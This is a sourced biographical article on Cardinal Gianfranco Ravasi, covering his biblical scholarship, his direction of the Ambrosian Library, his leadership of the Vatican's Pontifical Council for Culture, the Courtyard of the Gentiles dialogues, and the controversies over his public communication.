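# Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi: biblical scholar, librarian and head of the Vatican's culture department

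## Who is Gianfranco Ravasi, and what did he do before he went to the Vatican?

Gianfranco Ravasi (born 18 October 1942) is an Italian Catholic cardinal and biblical scholar. He directed the Ambrosian Library in Milan from 1989 to 2007, then headed the Pontifical Council for Culture, the Vatican department for relations with the world's cultures, until 2022. According to *Gianfranco Ravasi*, a profile by the literary festival Taobuk, he has written more than 150 volumes, including a book of daily readings published in 2025.

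The pope governs the Catholic Church through the Roman Curia, a group of departments in Rome called dicasteries. In *The Roman Curia*, Faggioli (2022) thinks people criticise the Curia more than they understand it. He describes the Vatican as a government, a monastery, a bank, a museum and a post office all at once, and notes that there is still no comprehensive study of how the Curia developed. A cardinal is a senior churchman appointed to that rank by the pope, and cardinals under 80 elect the next pope. Benedict XVI made Ravasi a cardinal in 2010, and Ravasi lost his vote when he turned 80 in October 2022.

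Ravasi taught exegesis, the close interpretation of a text from its language, form and historical setting, for more than thirty years. For example, older English Bibles open the Old Testament book of Ecclesiastes, or Qohelet in Hebrew, with "vanity of vanities". The Hebrew word translated as "vanity" is *hevel*, literally breath or vapour, so the line may be more about how briefly things last than about pride or pointlessness. To choose between these readings, an exegete looks at how the word is used elsewhere in the book, and at who was writing and when. Ravasi came to specialise in the wisdom books, including Qohelet, Job and Proverbs, which reflect on how to live and why people suffer.

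### From the classics to Scripture

Ravasi grew up between Merate and Osnago, small towns north-east of Milan. He planned to teach Greek and Latin but entered the Milan seminary instead. Cardinal Giovanni Colombo ordained him on 28 June 1966, when he was 23 and needed a special exception because of his age. His father was away in the war for part of his infancy, and Ravasi has said that this absence probably lies behind his search for "something permanent, for what is behind the transitory". The remark appears in *Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi*, a long and often sharply critical profile by College of Cardinals Report.

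After ordination he studied in Rome, at the Pontifical Gregorian University and at the Pontifical Biblical Institute, a Jesuit graduate school of Scripture. Paolo Gambi wrote in an admiring Catholic Herald profile, shortly before the 2013 conclave, that Ravasi learned about a dozen languages in this period, starting with the Greek of the Gospels and then Hebrew.

It is unclear which degree Ravasi took at the Biblical Institute. The official biography, the Holy See Press Office's *RAVASI Card. Gianfranco*, names the Gregorian and the Institute but no degree. The College of Cardinals Report contradicts itself. Its text says he earned a licentiate in Scripture (a postgraduate degree below the doctorate) at the Institute, while the list at the end gives a licentiate from the Gregorian and a doctorate from the Institute. Gambi also mentions a doctorate, but only to date something else. The licentiate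 in Scripture is the Institute's standard degree, which suggests that whoever compiled the list mixed up its entries. A doctorate is possible, but nothing in the official record confirms it, so a licentiate is the safer reading.

Accounts of Ravasi's archaeological work raise a similar problem. Gambi says he joined digs in Turkey, Iraq, Syria and Jordan during his studies, and a speaker's biography, Vatican Conference 2021's *Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi*, adds Israel. Several profiles, including Vatican Conference 2018's *Gianfranco Cardinal Ravasi* (2018), also say he spent summers working with "such figures as" Kathleen Kenyon and Roland de Vaux. Kenyon, a British archaeologist, excavated Jericho and then Jerusalem. De Vaux, a French Dominican, led the excavations at Qumran, where the Dead Sea Scrolls were found. The profiles repeat the claim in nearly the same words, so they are not independent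 evidence for it. It is possible, but Kenyon finished digging in Jerusalem in 1967 and de Vaux died in 1971, so Ravasi would have had to work with them as a student or soon after. None of these profiles names a site, a season or a find. Ravasi did have field experience in the region, but his reputation as a scholar came from his work on texts.

### Teaching and commentaries

From 1970 to 1989 Ravasi taught exegesis and Hebrew in Milan's seminaries. In 1974 he began lecturing on the wisdom books at the Theological Faculty of Northern Italy, and he continued until 2007, throughout his years at the library. By then he also sat on the Pontifical Biblical Commission, a panel of scholars that advises the Vatican on Scripture.

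His commentaries came out of this teaching. Vatican Conference 2021 singles out his three volumes on the Psalms and his commentaries on Job, Qohelet, the Song of Songs and the Book of Wisdom. The biblical books range from the Song of Songs, love poetry that never plainly names God, to the Book of Wisdom, a late Greek work that Catholics count as Scripture but most Protestants do not. Nearly all of them are in verse, and Ravasi has paid particular attention to the Bible as literature.

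Ravasi argued in a 2001 article in the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, which the College of Cardinals Report summarises, that knowledge of the biblical texts is necessary but not enough. Borrowing an image from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, he said people should read the Bible as a young man reads a letter from the girl he loves, as if she had written it for him alone. In Kierkegaard's version, the letter is in a foreign language, and the lover must work through it with a dictionary before he can properly begin to read it. An exegete's work is likewise a necessary preparation for reading the Bible with faith.

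Ravasi's comments on a Gospel passage about divorce show how he examined the meaning of a single word. Jesus forbids divorce outright in Mark and Luke, but in Matthew the ban has an exception for cases of *porneia*. Translators often use "fornication", which would make the exception cover sexual misconduct by a spouse. But the Greek word has a wider range, and some scholars take it here to mean marriages between close relatives, which Jewish law already prohibited. On that reading, the exception hardly loosens the ban. Ravasi discussed the verse at a Vatican press conference in September 2014, a month before bishops met in Rome to discuss the family. He did not choose between the readings, saying of *porneia*, "We don't know exactly what it was." He did conclude that the first Christians recognised an exception without doubting what Jesus had taught about the permanence of marriage, a historical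 conclusion that holds under either translation.

This caution is typical of the discipline, and it can frustrate people who want a ruling. The College of Cardinals Report repeatedly complains that Ravasi is ambiguous on moral questions. Some of what it objects to may be an exegete's habit of claiming no more than the evidence supports, but that would not explain his silence where Church teaching is explicit.

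### The Ambrosian Library

Ravasi became prefect, or director, of the Ambrosian Library in November 1989. Cardinal Federico Borromeo, an archbishop of Milan, founded it in 1607 and named it after Saint Ambrose, the city's fourth-century bishop and patron. It is also a picture gallery, and its best-known possession is the *Codex Atlanticus*, the largest collection of Leonardo da Vinci's drawings and notes. According to Gambi, Carlo Maria Martini, then archbishop of Milan and himself a biblical scholar, chose Ravasi for the post. Soglio (2017), introducing an interview with Ravasi in *Corriere della Sera*, counted him among Martini's closest collaborators.

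The College of Cardinals Report, which praises little else in Ravasi's career, credits him with a large part in reviving the library over eighteen years by computerising it and opening it up to the modern world. A Catholic blogger wrote in Communio's *Gianfranco Ravasi on the move to Milan, next Pope?* (2010) that he turned it into a cultural and intellectual destination. Their agreement is some evidence that the library improved, since the first source is hostile to him and the second is friendly. But neither gives visitor numbers, a budget or a date for the computer catalogue, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

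There is also indirect evidence in who came to the library and who left it. The novelist Umberto Eco, a passionate collector of old books, used to visit. Ravasi told Castagna (2016), in an interview for the Catholic daily *Avvenire* just after Eco's death, that the library had been the first "bridge" between them. They became friends, though both kept the friendship private, and Eco's interest in the Bible was a large part of it. In 2007, Benedict XVI filled two senior cultural posts from the Ambrosian. Cesare Pasini, Ravasi's deputy, went to run the Vatican Library, and Ravasi himself went to the Council for Culture. The Italian journalist Sandro Magister (2010), who has covered the Vatican for decades, noted both moves in *The Hits and Misses of Benedict at Bat in the Curia*, a survey of Benedict's appointments, and described the library as an institution of international renown.

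Ravasi's standing in Milan came only partly from the library. He was also a canon of Sant'Ambrogio, the basilica where Ambrose is buried, and his newspaper columns and Sunday television programme had made him known across Italy. Gambi thought that he had a bishop's prestige without being a bishop, and that many Italians saw the Church in him more than in the actual bishops.

### The Assisi report

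In 2005, by Magister's account, Ravasi was a serious contender to become bishop of Assisi, the town of Saint Francis. In the College of Cardinals Report's retelling, Cardinals Martini, by then retired, and Attilio Nicora, a conservative who had known Ravasi since the seminary, blocked the appointment. The Congregation for Bishops, the Curia department that vets candidates, turned him down over a phrase about Easter, that Jesus "did not rise, he arose". Magister added that some in Rome already suspected his exegesis of owing too much to Rudolf Bultmann, a twentieth-century German Protestant scholar. Bultmann held that the New Testament expresses its message through myth, which interpreters must strip away. He did not think that the resurrection was an event a historian could find in the past.

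In English the offending phrase barely makes sense, since "rise" and "arise" are nearly the same word. Gambi, who traces it to a 2002 article in the business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, translates it as "He was not raised; he arose." This version contrasts a passive verb with an active one, so it concerns who did the raising. The Greek New Testament often uses the passive. Paul's summary of the faith in his first letter to the Corinthians literally says that Christ was "raised" on the third day, with God understood as the one who raised him. Elsewhere Jesus acts for himself, as in John's Gospel, where he claims the power to lay down his life and take it up again. Catholic teaching accepts both ways of speaking. A theologian could fairly complain that Ravasi's "not" rejects half of the evidence, but on this reading the phrase does not deny the resurrection itself.

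It can also be read another way. Some New Testament texts hardly mention a return from the dead. The hymn in Paul's letter to the Philippians goes straight from the cross to God raising Jesus above every other name. In an Easter article for the same newspaper, Ravasi (2024) distinguished two languages the first Christians used for the event, "resurrection" and "exaltation-glorification", and said that they deserved long analysis. If he had that distinction in mind in 2002, "he arose" would mean that Jesus went up into the life of God, whereas "rise" would suggest a corpse returning to its old life, as Lazarus did in John's Gospel. A reader looking for Bultmann's influence would instead take the words to mean that nothing had happened to the body.

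The 2024 article does not mention the old phrase, and an author's views can change in twenty-two years, but it does bear on the suspicion. In it, Ravasi separates what he regards as history from what he regards as interpretation. He calls the women's discovery of the empty tomb a genuine historical fact, because ancient Semitic law gave a woman's testimony no force and nobody inventing the story would have picked such witnesses. He treats the angel's announcement that Jesus has risen as the theological explanation of that fact. He also reminds his readers that the Gospels never describe Jesus leaving the tomb, a scene that comes from apocryphal writings and from painters. Defenders of the resurrection often make the argument about the women, though historians dispute it. Bultmann, however, regarded the empty tomb as a legend, so a disciple of his would have had no reason to make that argument.

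It is unclear how much of the Assisi story is true, because the Vatican does not publish its deliberations over bishops. Gambi reports Ravasi's candidacy as a rumour and says that the sentence "probably" lost him the post. The blogger at Communio also mentions rumours, and says people mistook the phrase for heresy, but does not explain why it wasn't. Martini's part is the hardest to explain. He had put Ravasi in charge of the library, and a progressive cardinal seems unlikely to have vetoed a colleague over a daring remark about Easter. The two did not agree on everything, so Martini may have had some other reason. Ravasi had never run even a parish, which would have been a reasonable objection to giving him a diocese.

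Whatever happened in 2005 did not keep Ravasi out of favour for long. Early in 2007 the Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Tarcisio Bertone, telephoned to say that Benedict wanted him to write the meditations for the Good Friday procession at the Colosseum. The pope leads this service, which follows Jesus to his execution in fourteen stages, and millions watch it. The Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Writer awed over responsibility* (2007) reports that the size of the audience troubled Ravasi less than the comparison with Benedict, who had written the meditations two years earlier as a cardinal.

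Ravasi took his stations from the Gospel of Luke, while the previous year's text had followed the traditional series, which includes scenes that are not in the Bible. *Way of the Cross at the Colosseum* (Ravasi, 2007) begins like a lecture, with a date between the years 30 and 33 and a street in Jerusalem. The condemned man carries only the *patibulum*, the horizontal beam of the cross, because the upright is already standing on the hill. The meditations move from such details to the present. Pilate, who gives in to the crowd although he finds Jesus innocent, prompts a reflection on people who trample on truth to avoid trouble, and the women of Jerusalem prompt one on Jewish and Palestinian mothers. Five months later, Benedict called Ravasi to Rome to run the Council for Culture.

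## What did he do as the Vatican's head of culture?

The Holy See Press Office (2007) announced Ravasi's move to Rome in its bulletin for 3 September. Benedict had accepted the resignation of Cardinal Paul Poupard, who had reached the age limit, and named Ravasi to succeed him as president of the Pontifical Council for Culture. He also made Ravasi an archbishop and put him in charge of two smaller bodies, the Pontifical Commissions for the Cultural Heritage of the Church and for Sacred Archaeology. Because bishops in the Curia have no diocese to run, the pope assigned him a defunct one, Villamagna in Proconsulari, in what had been Roman North Africa. Benedict consecrated him on 29 September.

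Ravasi wanted the three offices to work together as part of one network linking everything in the Vatican that dealt with culture, according to *Holy See*, a report on his appointment by the Italian Catholic news agency SIR. Benedict took this further in 2012 by folding the heritage commission into the Council. His decree is dated 30 July, the day Ravasi left the commission according to the career database Catholic-Hierarchy. Ravasi's Holy See Press Office biography dates the merger to November, which is probably when the decree took effect.

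### What the Council could and could not do

John Paul II founded the Council in 1982. In 1993 he merged it with an older office for dialogue with non-believers, which Paul VI had set up in 1965. The norms in his short letter *Inde a Pontificatus* (John Paul II, 1993) gave the combined department four duties: to promote the meeting of the Gospel with contemporary cultures, to study unbelief and religious indifference, to foster the Church's relations with the world of culture, and to talk with people who have no religion, provided they are open to sincere cooperation. The first duty had a missionary purpose, since the meeting was supposed to make cultures "increasingly open to the Christian faith". Much of the later argument about Ravasi was over how far friendly conversation served that purpose.

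None of these duties allowed the Council to make laws, settle doctrine or discipline anyone. It came closest to such authority with the pontifical academies, the Vatican's learned societies, whose activities it coordinated, but it had to respect their freedom of research. In an interview with De Carolis (2021), in *The Pontifical Council for Culture*, Ravasi said that other departments did pastoral, administrative and legislative work inside the Church, whereas his faced outwards.

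The department was also small. Its own profile, the Holy See's *The Pontifical Council for Culture*, listed 19 staff in March 2012, including Ravasi and seven administrative and technical assistants. Its formal members were 22 cardinals, 11 bishops, a priest and two lay people, who met at least once every three years. A further 33 specialists gave advice. In 2021 the Council shared about €21 million with some thirty other Vatican bodies. Ravasi told De Carolis that outside partners and sponsors paid for most of its projects. This gave him unusual freedom for a Vatican official, because he could try almost anything as long as it attracted partners to fund it.

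Journalists called Ravasi the Vatican's culture minister. SIR wrote of the "Ministry of Culture" on the day of his appointment, and the *National Catholic Reporter* used "minister of culture" in the headline of a December 2010 interview by the American journalist John Allen. The comparison has some basis. The Holy See deals with governments as a state does, and the Council kept track of their cultural policies and helped represent the Vatican at UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. The Compendium of Cultural Policies and Trends, a reference work on national policies, lists the Council's tasks as the objectives of the Holy See's cultural policy. But culture ministers usually hand out public money and oversee national museums, while Ravasi had little money to hand out, and the Vatican Museums and the Vatican Library had their own directors.

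He made each official in his department responsible for one field, a change that the College of Cardinals Report credits with improving accountability. By January 2015 these fields included art, sport, mysticism, science and relations with states, according to Crux's *Vatican's smartest kid in the class keeps making waves* (2015).

### Under two popes

Benedict made Ravasi a cardinal on 20 November 2010 and gave him the Roman church of San Giorgio in Velabro as his title. In February 2013 Ravasi preached the Lenten retreat, a week of meditations for the pope and the Curia. Benedict had just announced that he would resign at the end of the month, so some of the listeners would soon choose his successor. Allen (2013), in *A spotlight on 'the most interesting man in the church'*, named Ravasi as a possible pope and thought the retreat could help or hurt his chances.

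Ravasi preached much as he wrote. One 38-minute talk drew on Aristotle, Pascal, Heidegger, the Dutch Jewish diarist Etty Hillesum and a saying about Muhammad. He also suggested in it that God may listen more closely to a blasphemous cry than to many Sunday prayers. The College of Cardinals Report calls this suggestion provocative, but it is less startling from a commentator on the Book of Job. There, Job accuses God of injustice, and God ends by telling Job's pious friends that they, unlike Job, have not spoken rightly.

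Heads of Curia departments lose their posts when a papacy ends, so Ravasi lost his on 28 February 2013. He voted in the March conclave that elected Francis. Catholic-Hierarchy dates his confirmation in office to 16 March, three days after the election, while the College of Cardinals Report dates it to 2014. Both may be right, because Francis first asked all the department heads to stay on temporarily and decided on each one later.

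On 3 May 2021 Ravasi moved from cardinal deacon to cardinal priest, a rank that cardinal deacons can request after ten years. The change affects precedence and ceremony, and he kept the same church.

### The Courtyard of the Gentiles

The Council's best-known programme began with a speech Benedict XVI (2009) gave to the Curia on 21 December. He said his recent visit to the Czech Republic, a largely unbelieving country, had made him think about agnostics and atheists. Talk of evangelisation might alarm them, he said, because they do not want to be an object of mission. He then turned to the Temple in Jerusalem, where Gentiles, or non-Jews, could enter only the outer court. In the Gospels, Jesus drives the traders out of the Temple, and in Mark he quotes Isaiah's line about a house of prayer for all nations. Benedict took this to mean that Jesus was clearing a space where Gentiles could pray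 to a God they hardly knew. He said the Church should open a similar court for people who find religion foreign but do not want to be left without God.

Ravasi built a programme of public debates on this idea and changed it in the process. In Benedict's image, the court lies outside the sanctuary, and the hope is that people will move inwards. Ravasi told Allen that he wanted each side to try to understand the other "in a situation of equality". He liked to say that faith and culture should meet in a duet and not a duel, a comparison in which neither side leads the other inwards. The Catholic organisation Opus Dei explains in an account of the project that a bass and a soprano can sing in harmony without either giving up its own voice.

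A typical Courtyard brings believers and non-believers together for a day or two, usually at a secular venue, to discuss a theme chosen for the host city. Scholars and public figures hold the main sessions, and the program often includes a more popular event for a general audience.

The launch in Paris on 24 and 25 March 2011 set the pattern for later events. Ravasi had spent months preparing it. The first public figure in France to offer help was Julia Kristeva, a philosopher and linguist who does not believe in God but has written about Saint Teresa of Ávila. Ravasi suggested inviting the actor Gérard Depardieu but was told that young people in France had lost interest in him. He also hoped that young people could question the pope by satellite, because, he told Allen, a message would have less force.

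The event opened on the Thursday evening at UNESCO's headquarters, where its director, Irina Bokova, presided before an audience of diplomats and cultural figures. On Friday morning the participants met at the Sorbonne, then moved to the Institut de France, home of the French academies, and to the Collège des Bernardins, a former Cistercian college. The theme was "Enlightenment, religions, common reason". Ravasi asked for freedom and rigour, and warned that no one would come out of a serious dialogue "unscathed". François Terré, a legal scholar, said that jurists find the Sermon on the Mount disturbing. Pavel Fischer, a former Czech ambassador, recalled living as a believer under a militantly atheist state.

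That night a crowd gathered in front of Notre-Dame for music and a light show, while the ecumenical community of Taizé led prayers inside the cathedral. Pope Benedict XVI addressed the crowd in a recording shown on large screens, *Video Message of His Holiness Benedict XVI* (2011). He thanked the Council for taking up his invitation, said that religions need not fear a just secularism, and urged even those who did not know God to seek him.

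Catholic News Agency (2011) reported that Ravasi was pleased and that the philosopher Luc Ferry, a non-believer, had asked him to collaborate on a book about John's Gospel. It is harder to tell what the non-believers thought of the discussions. SIR's *Church and Dialogue* (2011) gives the fullest account of the speeches, but at least four of the five speakers it quotes besides Ravasi and the pope were Christians.

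Sources date the Courtyard's foundation anywhere from 2009 to 2011, largely because some count from the idea, which dates from December 2009, and others from the programme, which began in March 2011. The College of Cardinals Report gives 2009, the year of Benedict's speech. In December 2010 Allen described the upcoming Paris event as the project's first major one. Catholic News Agency called Paris the "first-ever" Courtyard, and De Carolis wrote of a tenth birthday in 2021.

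By 2021 the Courtyard had become a foundation with its own scientific council. Ravasi counted "dozens and dozens" of events, held or planned, on subjects from prisons to fashion. Others took place in Stockholm, Bucharest and Argentina, and the foundation later published a document on artificial intelligence. The College of Cardinals Report says the project attracted attention at first but "has since disappeared from public view". Press interest may well have faded, although the Report cites reflections on the pandemic that Ravasi posted on the Courtyard's website.

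Its main objection is that Ravasi makes Christ one small piece in a mosaic of atheist, pagan and non-Catholic thinkers. It also describes a video from a Courtyard event in Argentina, which it dates to 2015. In the video, he follows a shaman and other worshippers around a blanket of offerings while they pray to Mother Earth and the Sun. The Report suggests this may have prepared the way for a disputed ceremony in the Vatican Gardens in 2019, but its only evidence is that the two look alike. A better question is whether Ravasi kept to the Courtyard's own rule that each voice in the duet should keep its identity, since joining another religion's rite goes further than listening to its followers.

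Ravasi's general answer was that people often avoid dialogue because they feel unable to defend their own beliefs. He added that dialogue works only when both sides have a serious and well-formed identity. The Report replies that this substitutes a psychological motive for the critics' reasons, which is fair, since some of them object to what the dialogue leaves out. He gave De Carolis a better answer, that cultural work prepares the ground for direct evangelisation but does not replace it. This is close to what Benedict had asked for, but it is very difficult to test because neither Ravasi nor his critics have shown what later happened to the people who took part.

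### Science and art

Ravasi had already drawn attention in 2008 by saying that the theory of evolution was compatible with the Bible and the Church's theology. Gambi quotes him in the Catholic Herald as adding that the Church had never condemned Darwin. Neither point changed Catholic teaching, since Pius XII had allowed research into the evolution of the human body in 1950 and John Paul II had called evolution more than a hypothesis in 1996. The compatibility is also fairly natural for an exegete, since he does not read the opening of Genesis as a scientific account.

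The statement led to a congress in 2009, for the 150th anniversary of *On the Origin of Species*. Ravasi told Allen that there had been "a bit of terror" about it in the Vatican. Some officials argued that the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the department that judges doctrine, should run any such meeting. Benedict backed Ravasi, and the congress went ahead. The Council's weakness could be useful, because scientists could speak at its events without anyone mistaking the discussion for a ruling. Ravasi came to treat the congress as a model and said that the Church could not talk to scientists in the language of apologetics, the defence of the faith. The Council's later meetings covered stem cells and, at its 2017 assembly, genetics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

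Ravasi wanted to repair what he called a "dramatic divorce" between artists and the Church. He invited hundreds of artists to meet Benedict at the Vatican in 2009. He had also hoped to bring sacred art to that year's Venice Biennale, one of the world's major exhibitions of contemporary art. Centofanti (2008), in *Reviving Christianity's Artistic Tradition*, reported that he wanted a presence "not direct, but parallel" to the main show.

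The Vatican's first pavilion opened in 2013, four years later than Ravasi had hoped, as part of the Biennale proper. Its theme, "Creation, De-Creation and Re-Creation", came from the early chapters of Genesis. The Council chose the Milan interactive video collective Studio Azzurro, the Czech photographer Josef Koudelka and the abstract painter Lawrence Carroll, and did not ask for devotional art. The New Statesman (2012) had warned that Ravasi's ambitions would depend on the quality of what the Vatican showed.

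The Vatican continued to have a pavilion at the Biennale. It later took part in the architecture Biennale too, with ten chapels on the island of San Giorgio by architects of different countries and faiths. Ravasi thought the chapels were extraordinarily effective with the public, though he was judging his own project. In 2024 his successor put the pavilion in a women's prison that was still in use, and Francis became the first pope to visit the Biennale. It remains unclear whether art made for exhibitions helps churches. Ravasi complained in 2013 that architects think about space and light but neglect the altar and the images, which are essential in a Catholic church.

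### The women's advisory group

In February 2015 the Council devoted its assembly to women. Beforehand, it released a video in which the Italian actress Nancy Brilli invited women to send in messages. English-speaking viewers found her performance flirtatious, and the Council quickly withdrew the English version. "I understand now we probably made a mistake with the actress," Ravasi told Crux.

Later attempts to hear from women were more successful. The Council formed a women's advisory group in 2015 and presented it to the press in March 2017, which is why sources give both years. The group had 37 members, including two Muslims, a Jewish woman and some non-believers. According to the College of Cardinals Report, it was the first such group set up by a Vatican department. Ravasi told De Carolis that the Curia had few qualified women who could comment on its work. He asked the members for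 their views on everything the Council did, as he did not want a committee on women's issues.

At the presentation he said that the women had already criticised some of his proposals and put forward others, including for the 2017 assembly. He added that if a member spoke in favour of women priests, which he thought she could legitimately do, newspapers would report that Cardinal Ravasi had suggested it. The Report takes this as a sign that he saw no problem in giving such women influence at the Vatican. They did have some influence, since they helped to prepare the assemblies and took part in them, but it was limited because the pope appointed the Council's formal members, nearly all of whom were cardinals and bishops. The Council later set up a youth forum along similar lines.

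### The Metropolitan Museum

The sharpest public criticism came in 2018 over "Heavenly Bodies", an exhibition on fashion and the Catholic imagination at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The Council coordinated the loan of objects from the Vatican, and Ravasi agreed because of the museum's importance and worldwide audience. Before the exhibition opened, the museum held the Met Gala, its annual fundraising party, where some celebrities wore costumes based on papal and liturgical dress.

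George Weigel, an American Catholic writer and biographer of John Paul II, attacked Ravasi in the magazine *First Things* on 6 June. In the passages that the College of Cardinals Report reproduces, he described the opening as vulgarity bordering on blasphemy and asked whether it had really surprised the cardinal. If not, he asked, "what precisely does Cardinal Ravasi know about contemporary culture"? Weigel also criticized the Courtyard, which had often featured Kristeva. He pointed to reports that she had been an informer for Bulgaria's communist secret service, which she denies, and accused her of lending intellectual respectability to some of the century's worst regimes. His title, "Craving Approval Isn't Evangelization", sums up his argument that the Council wanted famous people to like it and confused this with spreading the faith.

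The Vatican replied that the Council existed for this kind of work. "Our remit is to engage the world," one official said, calling the Met one of the world's most significant cultural institutions. Vatican officials, Ravasi included, reportedly had not known what the gala would be like. The support of Cardinal Timothy Dolan, the archbishop of New York, had reassured them, and Dolan attended the party.

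This defence is stronger for the exhibition than for the gala. Lending vestments to a major museum is ordinary cultural diplomacy, and the Vatican did not choose the guests' clothes. But the gala takes place every year, and its guests are known for dressing extravagantly to the exhibition's theme, so a department for contemporary culture could have foreseen the costumes. Weigel's wider charge is weaker, because one badly judged party is little evidence against debates in Paris or a congress on Darwin.

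### The 2022 merger

Crux reported in January 2015 that Francis's advisers were considering merging or abolishing some of the pontifical councils. Francis reformed the Curia with a new constitution, *Praedicate Evangelium*, dated 19 March 2022 and in force from 5 June. His stated aim was to fit the Curia's work more closely to the task of evangelisation. He merged the Council with the Congregation for Catholic Education to form a new Dicastery for Culture and Education, with a section for each.

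The culture section kept most of the Council's duties, including dialogue with non-believers and care for the Church's heritage. The education section gave the head of the new department powers that Ravasi never had, such as setting norms for Catholic schools and approving the statutes of church universities.

The merger ended Ravasi's presidency on 5 June 2022, four months before he turned 80. Giuseppe Versaldi, who headed the education department, was nearly as old. Curia heads offer their resignation at 75, but the pope decides when to accept it, and Francis had kept both men on. Francis gave no public reason, but a merger had been under discussion for years, and he may have seen little point in choosing new heads for departments that were about to disappear.

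On 26 September Francis named José Tolentino de Mendonça, a 56-year-old Portuguese cardinal, poet and biblical scholar, to lead the new department. The National Catholic Reporter (2022) called this the first major appointment since the constitution took effect. Some observers had expected a lay person, which the new rules allowed. Tolentino had attended the Council's 2009 meeting of artists, advised the Council from 2011 and become a member in 2020. Allen wrote in Angelus News' *For Vatican's new culture czar, beware of popes bearing gifts* that many people considered Ravasi perhaps the cleverest man in the Vatican after Benedict, and that his successor was taking on one of the Vatican's most complicated jobs.

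Ravasi continued to lead the archaeology commission for a few more months. The commission looks after Italy's Christian catacombs. In 2013 he had announced that the restored Catacombs of Priscilla in Rome were reopening, with virtual tours for people who could not visit. He retired from the commission on 25 November 2022, just over a month after his eightieth birthday.

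## How has he reached the public through columns, books, television and social media?

Ravasi's motto as a bishop is *Praedica Verbum*, "Preach the Word", from Paul's second letter to Timothy. He never had a parish of his own to preach in, and most of his audience has known him through newspapers, books, television and social media. He has continued this work since retiring.

### Columns and television

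The College of Cardinals Report, though hostile to Ravasi, describes his media presence as almost unmatched among senior churchmen. It lists four Catholic publications he wrote for: *Avvenire*, *L'Osservatore Romano*, the weekly *Famiglia Cristiana* and the monthly *Jesus*. It also lists *Il Sole 24 Ore*, where he reached readers who were not looking for religious writing.

Ravasi's daily column on the front page of *Avvenire* was called *Mattutino*, Italian for matins, an early prayer in the Church's day. Each column opened with a quotation, often from a novelist, poet or philosopher with no connection to the Church. He then explained the quotation in a paragraph or two and drew a moral or biblical point from it.

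Opening a column with a quotation suits a newspaper, because someone who would skip a commentary on Job may stop to read a sentence by Camus. But it is slightly odd for a biblical scholar, because the quotation appears without its context and readers depend on Ravasi to supply it.

In his *Famiglia Cristiana* column, *Pagine per l'anima* ("Pages for the soul"), he may begin with the Bible. One example is *Un pazzo furioso o un indemoniato?* ("A raving lunatic or a man possessed by a demon?"), whose title puts a question many modern readers would have about a man in the Gospels. The summary beneath it shifts the focus from the man's condition to Christ, who reveals his victory over evil by freeing the man from an unclean spirit.

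From 1988 to 2017 Ravasi also appeared on *Le frontiere dello Spirito* ("The Frontiers of the Spirit"), a religious programme that the commercial channel Canale 5 broadcast on Sunday mornings. He started a year before becoming prefect of the Ambrosian Library and was still on air ten years after joining the Curia. He probably learned from television how quickly an audience can lose interest, a problem he later raised with priests.

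### What the 150 books include

Taobuk credits Ravasi with writing all of his 150 or more books, but the College of Cardinals Report counts books "as author or collaborator", which would include works he only contributed to. Neither lists the books, so it is unclear how many he wrote alone. A total of 150 would mean about three a year over a career of roughly fifty years, during which he also ran a library and a Vatican department. That rate is easier to believe if the total includes shared volumes and short popular books as well as the long commentaries on Scripture.

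Mondadori published *Le parole e i giorni* ("Words and Days"), one of Ravasi's popular books, in 2008. The title plays on *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC in which Hesiod gives his brother advice on farming and honest living. The subtitle is *Nuovo breviario laico*, "a new lay breviary". A breviary is the book of psalms, readings and prayers that Catholic priests recite at set times each day. Ravasi kept the daily rhythm, but his entries, like his *Avvenire* column, consist of a quotation followed by a short reflection on it.

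The College of Cardinals Report objects that he compiled a "prayer book" containing reflections by atheists. Part of the disagreement comes from the Italian word *laico*, which can describe a Catholic who is not ordained or mean "secular". Ravasi used it in the broad sense, to include people with no religion, agnostics "and even atheists". An atheist's reflection would be out of place in a prayer book, but it is less surprising in a book of daily readings for people who may not pray. The headline of a February 2009 article in *L'Osservatore Romano*, published under Ravasi's name, described such reading as supplies of wisdom for everyday life.

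The wisdom books also offer a precedent. Most scholars think part of Proverbs draws on an older Egyptian work, the *Instruction of Amenemope*, so the biblical writers were willing to borrow good advice from people who worshipped other gods. A critic could reply that they absorbed it into a book about the God of Israel, while Ravasi names the authors he quotes. How much this difference matters depends on whether his reflections lead to a Christian point, which will vary from page to page.

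### Sermons and tweets

In November 2011 Ravasi warned that sermons risked becoming irrelevant. Churchgoers had grown used to the speed and excitement of television and computers, he argued, while priests still addressed them in theological language that was "grey, dull and flavorless". He told preachers to get to the heart of the matter and to use stories and colour. Priests could make their sermons livelier by staying closer to the Bible, which has plenty of both. He added that a Twitter message, then limited to 140 characters, could also communicate the faith.

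His case for vivid language has strong biblical support, since Jesus taught in parables and the prophets acted out their messages in the street. The Bible is less consistent on brevity. Much of Proverbs consists of two-line sayings that would fit in a tweet, but Job takes forty-two chapters. It needs many of them because readers must hear Job's friends explain his suffering at length to feel how inadequate their explanations are. Ravasi also spoke at length at times, including at the retreat he led for the Curia in 2013. He offered Twitter as an addition to the sermon and never suggested that tweets could replace it.

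Ravasi joined Twitter, now X, before Benedict XVI opened the papal account in December 2012. He has posted in Italian and English, mixing prayers and Bible verses with lines from Shakespeare, Jonathan Swift, Mark Twain and others. Before one trip to the United States, he announced that he was leaving for the land of Dickinson, Poe, Whitman and nine other American writers, without mentioning any churches or bishops.

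The College of Cardinals Report complains that he has also tweeted the words of Buddha and of Giordano Bruno, the Italian philosopher whom the Roman authorities burned at the stake in 1600. It objects that a cardinal who quotes such people without comment seems to approve of them. The report says Bruno was executed for occult practices, but the Inquisition condemned him for heresy.

### Lou Reed and David Bowie

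When the American rock musician Lou Reed died on 27 October 2013, Ravasi tweeted lines from his song "Perfect Day". The College of Cardinals Report dates the tweet to 29 October, but London's *Daily Telegraph* covered it on the 28th, under a headline saying that the Vatican was leading the tributes. When David Bowie died in January 2016, Ravasi quoted his song "Space Oddity" in a tweet. The Report recalls the headline "Vatican Praises David Bowie" and treats both tweets as praise for artists whose lives and work conflicted with Catholic morals. It also says that Ravasi somewhat changed his position after criticism of the Reed tweet.

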